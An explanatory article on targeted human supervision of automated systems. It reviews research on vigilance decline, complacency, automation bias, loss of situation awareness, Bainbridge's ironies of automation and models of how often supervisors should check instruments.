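# Targeted supervision of automated functions: focusing human oversight where automation is likely to fail

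## Supervisory control and the case for selective attention

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. A pilot supervises an autopilot, a control-room operator supervises a refinery, and a radiologist supervises software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The machine usually does more than one person can follow in detail. One response is targeted supervision, in which the supervisor gives more attention to the functions, situations or cases where the automation is more likely to fail, or where a failure would have worse consequences, and less to the rest.

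The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* that a manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed action and then report the results in summary form. A computer can stand in for the staff. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also "closes a control loop", meaning that it acts on the world, senses the result and corrects itself without waiting for the person. In the simplest case, the supervisor only overrides one automatic action, as when a lift operator sees a late passenger coming and presses the "door open" button.

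Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps. An operator in an automated chemical plant would go through them roughly as follows:

1. Planning: the operator decides what to hand over to the computer and when to shut it down.
2. Instructing: the operator programs those decisions into the computer.
3. Monitoring: the operator watches the process run and makes small adjustments, such as changing the temperature that a controller holds.
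4. Intervening: the operator breaks into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
5. Learning: the operator draws on the experience to plan better next time.

Monitoring and adjusting alternate at very short intervals, while lessons feed back into plans only after a long delay. Targeted supervision mostly concerns monitoring and intervening, although what operators learn should change where they look.

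Sheridan and Hennessy trace the staff analogy to a 1967 paper by Ferrell and Sheridan. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, then applied supervisory control to remotely operated underwater vehicles. Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, credit the 1978 report with the first scale of automation, whose ten levels ran from fully manual work to full automation. Interest in supervisory control has since spread to AI, partly because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

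### Three arrangements

A hypothetical supermarket self-checkout area shows why attention is the scarce resource. One attendant looks after eight tills, each charging for an item every four seconds, so two items go through every second. If a proper check takes eight seconds, checking every item would take sixteen attendants, so the one attendant can check at most one item in sixteen.

The shop could have the attendant approve the charge for every item at every till. No charge would go through without a person's consent, but the queue would move only as fast as the attendant could approve charges, and the attendant would soon feel pressure to press "approve" without checking.

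Alternatively, the tills could run freely while the attendant watches continuously and steps in at any mistake. Customers would no longer wait, but one person cannot follow eight screens at once. Fewer screens would not entirely solve the problem, because watching a machine that rarely fails is dull. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job that can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

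Under the remaining arrangement, selective attention, the tills run freely and the attendant looks at only some items. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that monitoring can be continuous, scheduled or conditional on some event. The last two are selective. An organisation can also mix the arrangements, for instance by letting routine transactions through and requiring approval for the few that look suspicious.

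To some extent, supervisors attend selectively whether or not anyone plans it. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in a complex system at once, and that supervisors tend to act intermittently. The practical choice is therefore whether to select deliberately or by habit or accident. Supervisors who select badly can rely on automation too much or too little. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a trade-off between automation bias, which is following an automated aid instead of checking other evidence, and doing everything oneself. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, operators who distrust a system spend much additional time checking low-level functions, and beyond some point they would rather do the task by hand.

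### Reliability, base rate and the four outcomes

To select well, the attendant needs some idea of where the mistakes are. Reliability is the share of cases in which an automated function does its task correctly under stated conditions. The base rate of failure is the share of all cases in which it fails, whether or not there was a warning. If the tills charge correctly for 99% of items on an ordinary day, the base rate of failure is 1%, or 100 items in every 10,000.

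Suppose also that each till has a scale under the bagging area and lights a lamp when an item's weight differs from what the till expects. The lamp is a reliability signal, meaning any information that tells the supervisor how likely the automation is to be wrong now. Every item falls into one of four cells:

| | Till is wrong | Till is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | Hit: 80 | False alarm: 495 | 575 |
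| Lamp off | Miss: 20 | Correct rejection: 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A hit is a real failure that triggers a warning, and a miss is one that doesn't. A false alarm is a warning without a failure, and a correct rejection is a case with neither. These terms come from signal detection theory, which describes how well a detector distinguishes its target from everything else.

The table shows the basic argument for selective attention. Fewer than 6% of the items have a lit lamp, but those items include 80% of the mistakes. The attendant has just enough time to check all the lit items. An attendant who picked the same number of items at random would, on average, come across about six of the 100 mistakes.

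The table also shows why a good warning can seem unreliable. Only about one lit lamp in seven marks a real mistake, because correct charges are much more common than wrong ones. If the shop improved the tills to 99.9% reliability and left the scale as it was, 10,000 items would include ten mistakes, and the lamp would light for eight of them and for about 500 correct charges. Roughly one lit lamp in 63 would then mark a real mistake. The attendant would have much less reason to hurry over, even though the scale would be as sensitive as before.

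Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that a person on the track could be killed if an automated train fails to detect them, whereas a false alarm might only cause unnecessary braking and a delay. This is a reason to favour a very sensitive detector, but the same paper cites earlier experiments in which false alarms often damaged people's performance and their trust in the automation more than misses did. According to the paper, it is doubtful that those results generalise, since most of the experiments used detection tasks that were difficult for people. How many false alarms to accept therefore depends on the people who receive them as well as on the direct consequences of each kind of error.

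A person who checks the output is a detector too. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the human overseer, who has to pick out inaccurate and unfair outputs. After the lamp lights, the attendant can still approve a wrong charge or change a correct one, so a second table of the same shape would describe the attendant's judgement.

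### The chain from prediction to intervention

For targeted supervision to prevent a failure, five things have to go right:

- The failure is predictable to some degree. If mistakes fell entirely at random, no signal could do better than chance and the attendant might as well pick items blindly.
- A signal carries the prediction to the supervisor.
- The supervisor looks.
- The supervisor recognises the fault.
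- The supervisor can still act in time.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, disputes that the second condition follows from the first. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists as a flawed assumption the belief that automated systems will hand control to a person when something atypical happens. Many systems cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no way to escalate, meaning to pass a case or decision to a person.

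Failures to look and failures to recognise also need separate treatment, because their remedies differ. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) describes an experiment in which people searched images for armed individuals. The researchers classed a missed target as a search error if the person's gaze never landed on it, and as a recognition error otherwise. A brighter lamp may help an attendant who never turned round, but it will do little for one who looked at the screen and could not tell one variety of apple from another.

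The last condition depends on the pace of the work. At the tills, the attendant has until the customer pays and leaves. A driver supervising a car's steering may have a second or two. The EDPS says human judgement can help in unforeseen situations only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that supports intervening quickly.

Because every link has to hold, the probabilities multiply. Suppose the lamp comes on for 0.8 of the mistakes (this figure covers the first two links together), the attendant looks at 0.9 of the lit lamps, recognises 0.9 of the mistakes looked at, and corrects 0.8 of the recognised mistakes before the customer has gone:

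0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.52

Out of 100 mistakes, 80 light the lamp, and the attendant looks at 72 of these, recognises about 65 and corrects about 52. Each step seems reliable on its own, but together they let nearly half of the mistakes through. If the attendant made the same number of checks at random, with the same skill, they would correct only about four.

The result of this calculation can never exceed the weakest link, so a perfect signal is of little help to a supervisor who always arrives too late. Improving one link can also weaken another. Suppose the shop makes the scale more sensitive, so that it catches 95 mistakes in 100 but lights 1,250 lamps instead of 575. The attendant has time for only 625 checks, so half of the lit lamps now go unchecked. The product becomes 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.34, which means the shop corrects fewer mistakes even though the scale catches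 more.

Multiplying these figures gives an exact result only if each one describes the cases that remained after the previous step. A recognition rate from a laboratory, where people knew that faults were coming, may not apply to an attendant near the end of a shift. The product also leaves out mistakes that the attendant happens to notice when no lamp is on. It is therefore best used as a rough guide to where the losses are.

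Other researchers list similar conditions without putting numbers on them. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information is available, whether overseers detect it and interpret it correctly, whether they are able to act, and whether an intervention is feasible. Sterz and colleagues require causal power (the person can change the outcome), epistemic access (the person knows enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The chain above has no counterpart to fitting intentions, but an attendant who sees a mistake and has time to correct it will still let it through if they don't care.

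### Targeting by function, by situation and by case

Supervisors can aim their attention at three levels of detail, and each level requires different knowledge.

Targeting by function means supervising some functions more closely than others at all times. If the tills read barcodes almost perfectly but often confuse one loose fruit with another, the attendant should focus on loose fruit. This requires little more than a record of past errors and what they cost. An error's cost can matter more than its frequency. A function that fails once in 100 uses and loses £5 each time costs an average of 5p per use, while one that fails once in 10,000 uses and loses £50,000 each time costs an average of £5 per use. The second function deserves far more attention, even though it fails a hundred times less often.

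Targeting by situation means increasing human attention under particular conditions. The EDPS gives the example of self-driving cars, which may depend on road markings that are missing or damaged. It also cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Someone has to know in advance which conditions are risky, and someone or something has to notice when they arise. The EDPS adds that a system should have safeguards that stop it from operating beyond its limits, even if the operator knows those limits.

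Targeting by case selects individual outputs for human review. An automated system for welfare claims might pass a claim to an official because the applicant's income records conflict with the declared income, while it decides thousands of similar claims alone. Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal version called conformal prediction, in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The machine acts alone if the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. They report that, for certain tasks, decisions were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. Even with a 95% guarantee, some of the answers that the machine acts on alone can be wrong.

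Targeting by case uses attention most efficiently, but it relies heavily on the signal, which often comes from the same machine that makes the mistakes. Suppose a shop starts selling a new variety of pear, and the tills misidentify it as a cheaper one of about the same weight. The scale detects nothing unusual, so no lamp comes on. The attendant will miss every one of these mistakes unless they know that new fruit causes trouble and check it without waiting for a lamp.

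## How people fail when they must watch reliable automation

To catch the mispriced pears, the attendant has to keep watching tills that are nearly always right, with no lamp to help. People tend to do this kind of work badly, and researchers distinguish four ways in which it goes wrong:

| Problem | What the attendant does | Main cause | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | Watches the screens, but notices fewer mistakes as the shift goes on | Long periods in which little happens | Detection rate and response time, compared over time |
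| Complacency | Rarely checks the screens, because there are bags to pack | Other work competes for attention, and the tills are usually right | Missed failures, eye tracking, questionnaires |
| Automation bias | Sees an odd price, but accepts it because the lamp is off | The aid's output takes the place of other evidence | Errors when the aid is wrong, compared with unaided work |
| Loss of situation awareness | Notices trouble, but doesn't know what the till has done or how to take over | Little involvement while the machine does the task | Questions about the current state; speed and quality of takeover |

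Any of these problems can cause the attendant to miss a mistake, so counting missed mistakes is not enough to identify the cause. The right remedy depends on that cause. A break may help an attendant who has been staring at screens for an hour, but it will not help one who ignores the screens because customers keep asking for bags.

### Vigilance decline

Vigilance, or sustained attention, is the ability to keep watching for rare and unpredictable events. In a typical experiment, someone watches a display for a long time and has to respond whenever a signal appears. People usually detect a smaller share of the signals near the end of the session than early on.

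In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about operators in the process industries, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from such experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She argued that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. The half-hour is probably best treated as a rough guide, because performance depends on the task as well as the time spent watching.

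*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment by Manly and colleagues in which detection rates rose strongly with the probability of a signal. As a machine becomes more reliable, its failures become rarer, and its supervisor may become more likely to overlook them.

It is less clear why vigilance declines. One explanation is that monitoring is hard work: several studies have found it stressful and mentally demanding, even though the person seems to be doing nothing. Another is that people's minds wander when a task is easy, long and monotonous. Gouraud and colleagues cite a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, who asked pilots at set moments during an approach what they were thinking about. Pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they did not need to interact with the system.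 The automation gave them time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated things instead. Both explanations could be true, since a tired person's mind may be more likely to wander.

Some evidence also comes from real operations. According to Gouraud and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues searched NASA's database of aviation incident reports for cases of suspected over-reliance on automation, and judged that 77% of them involved a probable failure of vigilance. However, "vigilance failure" in an incident report can mean any failure to notice something, so the figure does not show that the crews were attentive at first and then lost focus, as people do in the laboratory.

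### Complacency

A complacent supervisor checks the automation less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to show that complacency affects performance. Its two experiments tested 40 people using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. The first appears to be the 24-person experiment described earlier in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992).

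Participants in the 1992 report did two tasks by hand. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and they pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels right. A third task, watching four meters for faults, was automated. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the automation detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press the correct key.

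The researchers varied how reliable the automation was:

- **Constant reliability.** For half of this group the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every block, which left two for the person. For the other half it caught nine (56.25%), which left seven.
- **Variable reliability.** The automation alternated between the same two levels every ten minutes.

Both conditions left people with four or five faults per block on average, so any difference in detection should come from the consistency of the automation and not from the number of faults. Detection did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the next eleven, people whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate under constant reliability stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation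 off for the last 20 minutes, people who had worked under constant reliability improved but did not catch up with the other group.

Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form an attitude to a device when they first meet it, and the attitude hardens each time the device behaves the same way. If the automation keeps changing, they have less chance to form a fixed view of it. The data rule out some simpler explanations. People with variable automation did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so they had not neglected those tasks to watch the meters, and their response times were no different.

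More surprisingly, people with 87.5% reliable automation did not differ significantly from people with 56.25% reliable automation, as long as the level was constant. The subgroups were small, so it would be risky to conclude that reliability itself doesn't matter. Both levels are also far below what anyone would accept in a cockpit. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could also be a problem with automation that is 99% reliable or better, but their experiment did not test this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

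In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the meters was their only task, whether reliability was constant or variable. The participants were therefore able to do the monitoring, but they turned their attention elsewhere when they had other work to do. This shift of attention distinguishes complacency from a decline in vigilance.

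Participants also had good reason to focus on the other tasks. At the start of the 1992 experiment, the researchers told them that the meters would be automated, so they should focus on tracking and fuel. The researchers added that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch what it missed. Many real supervisors get similar instructions. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that favouring manual tasks may be rational when an aid is highly reliable, so calling a supervisor complacent requires some standard for how often they should have looked.

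This makes complacency hard to measure. A missed failure is the simplest sign, but inferring complacency from a miss and then using it to explain the miss is circular. Eye tracking is more direct. Merritt and colleagues report that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the relevant part of the screen. But two attempts to reduce complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen did not work, which suggests that people can have a display in view without attending to it.

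Questionnaires measure a person's general tendency to be complacent rather than how that person actually monitors automation. Merritt and colleagues tested a new questionnaire on 475 people online. Answers to its questions about monitoring correlated with how often people said they would check automation in imaginary scenarios, but the correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. People may also behave differently at the end of a long shift than they say they would.

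### Automation bias

People who follow an aid instead of checking other evidence can make two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, although other evidence pointed to a problem. An attendant makes this error by ignoring an obviously wrong price because the lamp is off. In an error of commission, the person follows the aid's wrong advice although better evidence contradicts it, as when the till suggests that a pear is an apple and the attendant changes a correct entry to match.

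*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reviews the experiments behind the term. Mosier and colleagues found both kinds of error among pilots in a simulated flight. Skitka and colleagues then gave students a similar monitoring task, with or without an automated aid. They told the students with the aid that it was not completely reliable, but that all the other instruments were 100% reliable. A reliable aid helped people make more correct responses, but people with an imperfect aid were more likely to make errors than those with no aid. Many followed the imperfect aid even when the other instruments contradicted it.

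Some students would have missed the same events without any aid, so only the errors beyond those that unaided people made count as evidence of bias.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) class both monitoring failures and biased decisions as "misuse" of automation, meaning relying on it too much. Evidence from breast-cancer screening suggests that the remedy this implies, making people trust automation less, is too simple. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. A clinician looks at the images and the marks, and decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Earlier studies had concluded that the software on average either helped or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors by some clinicians on some cases and increased errors by other clinicians or on other cases. An average can easily hide this. If the marks help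 clinicians find five cancers they would have missed, and cause them to miss five others they would have found, the total does not change.

Some of the readers affected in this way said that they distrusted the software. Alberdi and colleagues propose three ways in which it could lead a reader to miss a cancer:

- The reader searches less thoroughly. Sensitive software also marks many harmless areas, and a reader who takes time to explain each mark has less time for the rest of the image.
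- The reader treats the marks as a diagnosis. For example, a reader decides to recall a patient, sees that the software has marked nothing, and changes the decision, even though the official procedure forbids this.
- The reader becomes less cautious about borderline features. Without the software, a moderately suspicious shape would lead to a recall. With it, the reader waits to see whether a mark appears.

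The paper presents these as plausible conjectures and doesn't claim the list is exhaustive. The point about searching matters most for the argument about trust, because a reader who distrusts the software and carefully examines every mark may be more exposed to this problem than one who trusts the software and moves on. More accurate software would presumably waste less of the reader's time on false marks, but the absence of a mark would also be more persuasive.

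Automation bias and complacency overlap. An attendant who never looked at the price because the lamp was off has both checked too little and taken the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. The distinction is still useful, because people who check everything can still make errors of commission by giving too little weight to evidence that contradicts the aid.

### Out of the loop

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on. Endsley and Kiris, as summarised by Gouraud and colleagues, divide it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A person who has lost any of these while a machine does the work is "out of the loop".

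Aviation accidents illustrate the first two levels. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not perceive that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. It crashed in clear weather. Before a crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the pilots entered a descent setting in the wrong units and did not understand what they had instructed the autopilot to do. The autopilot followed the setting, and the plane came down far more steeply than they expected. The display showed the number, but only the selection button showed the unit.

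Researchers can measure situation awareness by asking people about the state of the system while they supervise it. Gouraud and colleagues report that air traffic controllers who only monitored the traffic were slower to answer such questions and recalled less as the traffic grew heavier. Researchers can also hand over control and record what happens. Wickens and Kessel found that people removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately than people who had stayed in control.

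The effect may depend on how long a person has been out of the loop. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues describes another experiment, in which people switched between manual and automated control every ten minutes. While the automation ran a task, it occasionally behaved slightly oddly, for instance by letting the target drift. Participants later reported half of these oddities in the tracking task, 40% in the meter task and only 25% in the fuel task. This suggests that they followed the automated task only loosely, although the researchers had discouraged them from looking for oddities. But when people took the task back, they did it no worse than before. Ten minutes away seems to do little lasting harm to performance in a simple simulation, but that is very different from taking over a refinery after months of watching it run itself, particularly if something is already going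 wrong.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper explains why these problems are hard to eliminate through design. She describes a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and tries to remove them by automating whatever is easy to automate. This leaves the operator with the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Parasuraman and Riley later called this practice automation "abuse", meaning that designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, so the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation.

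Two main tasks remain after automation: taking over when something goes wrong, and monitoring in the meantime. Bainbridge argues that automation undermines both.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Taking over also requires knowing what the process is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't do this. Something is probably also wrong with the process at that point, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

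Operators have trouble staying vigilant when they monitor automation. An alarm can detect faults for them, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. Making operators write down readings at intervals doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A good control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the system can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

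Bainbridge's most fundamental objection is that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". An organisation automates certain decisions because a computer makes them better than a person does, then asks a person to confirm that they are right. The computer may use more factors, and process them faster, than the person can follow, so the person can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But if the organisation automated the decisions because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why human judgement should be the test.

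Bainbridge's objection is strongest when checking a decision is about as hard as making it, but checking is often much easier. A pilot who could not land as precisely as the autopilot can still see that the plane is heading for the wrong runway. Supervision can therefore still be useful, but the objection suggests that supervisors should concentrate on errors a person can recognise, and that an organisation should not count on them to find the others.

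Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training, because they rarely need a person and so give operators less practice than systems with frequent alarms do.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If Bainbridge is right, the more a machine normally does for people, the worse they should cope when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counts as more automated if it does more of the work at a given stage or covers later stages. For example, a medical system that recommends a treatment is more automated than one that only offers a diagnosis.

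For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. It is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern. The average was +0.51 for performance in routine operation, −0.34 for performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Workload also tended to fall with more automation. Situation awareness and performance after a breakdown seemed most likely to suffer when a system went beyond analysing information and began to select actions.

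Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The evidence for the benefits is stronger than the evidence for the harms, partly because some experiments didn't measure what happened after a failure. Kendall's tau also reflects how consistently a measure rises or falls, not by how much, so an average of −0.34 could reflect small losses or disastrous ones.

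Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, question whether the effect exists outside simple laboratory tasks. They tested expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant, and did not find the predicted trade-off. In a separate response to David Kaber, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind. If the behaviour of a complex system emerges from many interacting parts, researchers cannot simply use experiments on simple systems to deduce how its operators will perform.

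Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation, measures and results of the 2020 study limit what anyone can conclude from it. A single study that finds no effect may have missed a real one, especially if experts are hard to recruit and each scenario takes a long time to run. But the critics also raise a fair point about laboratory studies. Participants in short experiments know much less about the system than experts do, and they often face a failure in which the automation stops working. The autopilot at Mont Sainte-Odile kept working, and it is unclear how results about sudden breakdowns apply to a machine that correctly carries out a mistaken instruction.

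*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on driving as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when partial automation was on, but others did not.

It seems reasonable to treat the lumberjack effect as a risk to test for in each system rather than a law. Jamieson and Skraaning dispute only the claim that adding automation predictably makes people worse at handling its failures in complex work. Even if they are right, operators may still monitor poorly at every degree of automation.

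### Why more effort is not enough

Telling supervisors to concentrate harder and check everything is unlikely to prevent these failures. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that working in a team does not reliably prevent it. The conclusion about training may not hold when people experience automation failures for themselves during the training.

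Extra checking also takes time away from other tasks. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

Suppose a control room operator needs 50 seconds of every minute for manual work and spends the remaining ten checking ten automated functions for one second each. If it takes three seconds to recognise a fault, all of these checks are useless. Checking all ten functions properly would take 30 seconds, leaving the manual work 20 seconds short. The operator could instead check three functions properly in nine seconds, without taking time from the manual work.

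The other seven functions would then go unwatched, so this is an improvement only if the operator has chosen the right three. A reliability signal could help the operator choose, but it could also lead to automation bias in a new way. An operator who gets used to warnings about three functions may take the lack of warnings about the other seven as proof that they are working.

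## How often a supervisor should look at each function

A control room operator who can properly check only three functions out of ten must also decide how often to check each of the three. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly with pilots and instrument panels in mind. They use the term "sampling rate" for how often a person looks at a function or indicator. Some of their models calculate how often a person should look, others predict how often a person will look, and several are meant to do both.

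### Senders: matching looks to the speed of the signal

John Senders, a human factors researcher, proposed that a person who wants to keep track of an instrument should look at it about 2W times per second. W is the bandwidth of the instrument's signal, which is the highest frequency it contains, in cycles per second (Hz). He based this on the Nyquist–Shannon theorem from communications engineering, under which reconstructing a signal requires at least 2W regular samples per second. For example, if a needle's fastest back-and-forth swing takes four seconds, its bandwidth is 0.25 Hz and the person should look at it every two seconds. If the fastest swing takes a minute, a look every 30 seconds is enough.

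A designer can use this rule to estimate how much attention a panel will need before it is built. *Human Visual Sampling Processes* (Senders, Carbonell and Ward, 1969) quotes an earlier paper in which Senders complained that people feared every new instrument would overload the pilot but had no way to check. In one of his experiments, six dials had bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz. These add up to 1.2 Hz, so the panel needs 2.4 looks per second. If each look takes 0.4 seconds, reading the six dials takes 0.96 seconds of every second, which leaves almost no time for a seventh.

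This sum assumes that people attend to one thing at a time. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) review the evidence for this assumption in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* and mostly accept it, although they acknowledge that the psychologist Donald Hebb thought the unity of attention had been exaggerated.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested the rule. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit, while a camera filmed their eyes. The number of looks per second at each dial was close to 0.05 + 2.44W, slightly more than the rule requires. In later experiments with six dials and five high school students, the rate was close to 0.18 + 0.61W.

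Each set of results lay almost perfectly on a straight line, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but one line was four times as steep as the other. A high correlation shows that people look more often at faster dials, but not that they look as often as the rule requires. The rule requires 0.96 looks per second at the fastest of the six dials and 0.06 at the slowest, while the fitted line gives about 0.47 and 0.20 respectively. People may have returned to the slow dials because they forgot where the pointers were. They may also have read each pointer's speed along with its position, which would halve the looks they needed but would not explain why the two experiments differed.

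A needle can also be still because something is controlling it well, which is a more serious problem for someone who supervises automation. Senders and colleagues recorded the eye movements of three pilots in a flight simulator. For one pilot on final approach, the correlation between predicted and actual attention was negative. They inferred that he was controlling the aircraft very tightly, so his instruments moved little because he was watching them so closely. An automatic controller can also keep a needle still. If it hides a leak by compensating for it, as Bainbridge feared, a supervisor who follows Senders's rule will seldom look at the needle even though there is a fault to find.

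The rule is meant for reconstructing every movement of a needle, which supervisors rarely need to do. They usually only want to know whether the needle has crossed a limit. Senders and his co-workers therefore developed models of conditional sampling, in which the time until the next look depends on the last reading. The observer looks again soon if the needle was near its limit, but can wait if it was near its average.

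### Carbonell: reading the costliest instrument to neglect

Jaime Carbonell added the cost of a mistake. In his model, the instruments form a queue for the pilot's eyes, and every look at one of them postpones the others. As Senders and colleagues explain it, the pilot chooses the next instrument as follows:

1. The last reading of each instrument serves as the best guess of its present value. The uncertainty around that guess grows with time, partly because the pilot forgets.
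2. From the guess and the uncertainty comes a probability, P, that the instrument has passed its danger mark.
3. The model multiplies the cost of passing the mark, C, by P/(1 − P). The result is the risk of not looking.
4. The pilot reads the instrument with the highest risk. This removes the uncertainty about that instrument, while the risks of the others continue to grow.

Suppose that passing the danger mark on the altimeter carries a penalty of 10 units and has a probability P of 5%. The risk is 10 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.53. The penalty for the engine temperature gauge is only 1 unit, but the pilot hasn't read it for some time and P has reached 40%. Its risk is 1 × 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so the pilot reads the temperature next. If the model multiplied penalty by probability, the altimeter would have the higher risk, at 0.5 compared with 0.4. Because P/(1 − P) rises steeply as P approaches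 1, the pilot reads even an instrument with a small penalty once trouble becomes likely enough.

According to Eisma and colleagues, an experiment by Carbonell and co-workers supported the model, but the model has received little attention since. The model requires a cost and a danger mark for every instrument, and the researchers had to estimate these or adjust them to match what the pilots did. If researchers choose the costs that best reproduce a pilot's eye movements, a good fit is weaker evidence that the pilot was weighing costs.

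### Sheridan: looking when it pays

In his 1970 paper *On how often the supervisor should sample*, Thomas Sheridan argued that a supervisor should look at a process again once the expected gain from a fresh reading exceeds the cost of getting it. Just after a look, the supervisor knows the state of the process and can choose a suitable setting, but this knowledge gradually goes out of date.

Suppose that walking to a greenhouse to read the thermometer costs a grower £1 of her time. Ten minutes after the last reading, a new one would let her improve the heater setting by an amount worth an expected 20p, so she should wait. After an hour, the expected gain is £1.50, which is enough to justify the walk.

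In Sheridan's model, a reading has value only if it could change what the supervisor does. If the heater is already at its maximum and she would leave it there whatever the thermometer showed, a reading has no value, however uncertain she is about the temperature. Under Senders's rule, she would keep looking as long as the temperature kept changing. Sheridan's model is therefore more useful for deciding what to ignore, but Eisma and colleagues noted that nobody had tested it with eye tracking.

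### SEEV: where people actually look

Wickens and colleagues, who also described the lumberjack effect, developed the SEEV model to predict where people will look. It has four factors:

- Salience is how much something stands out, as a flashing light does.
- Effort is how far the eyes or head have to move to see it. More effort makes a look less likely.
- Expectancy is how often the supervisor expects something to happen there. It corresponds to Senders's bandwidth.
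- Value is how important it is to notice what happens, or how much a miss would cost.

To look in the most useful places, a supervisor would rely mainly on expectancy and value. Salience helps only if the things that stand out also matter. Effort is worth considering because long eye movements take time, but it may also lead people to avoid an important display merely because it is inconvenient to look at.

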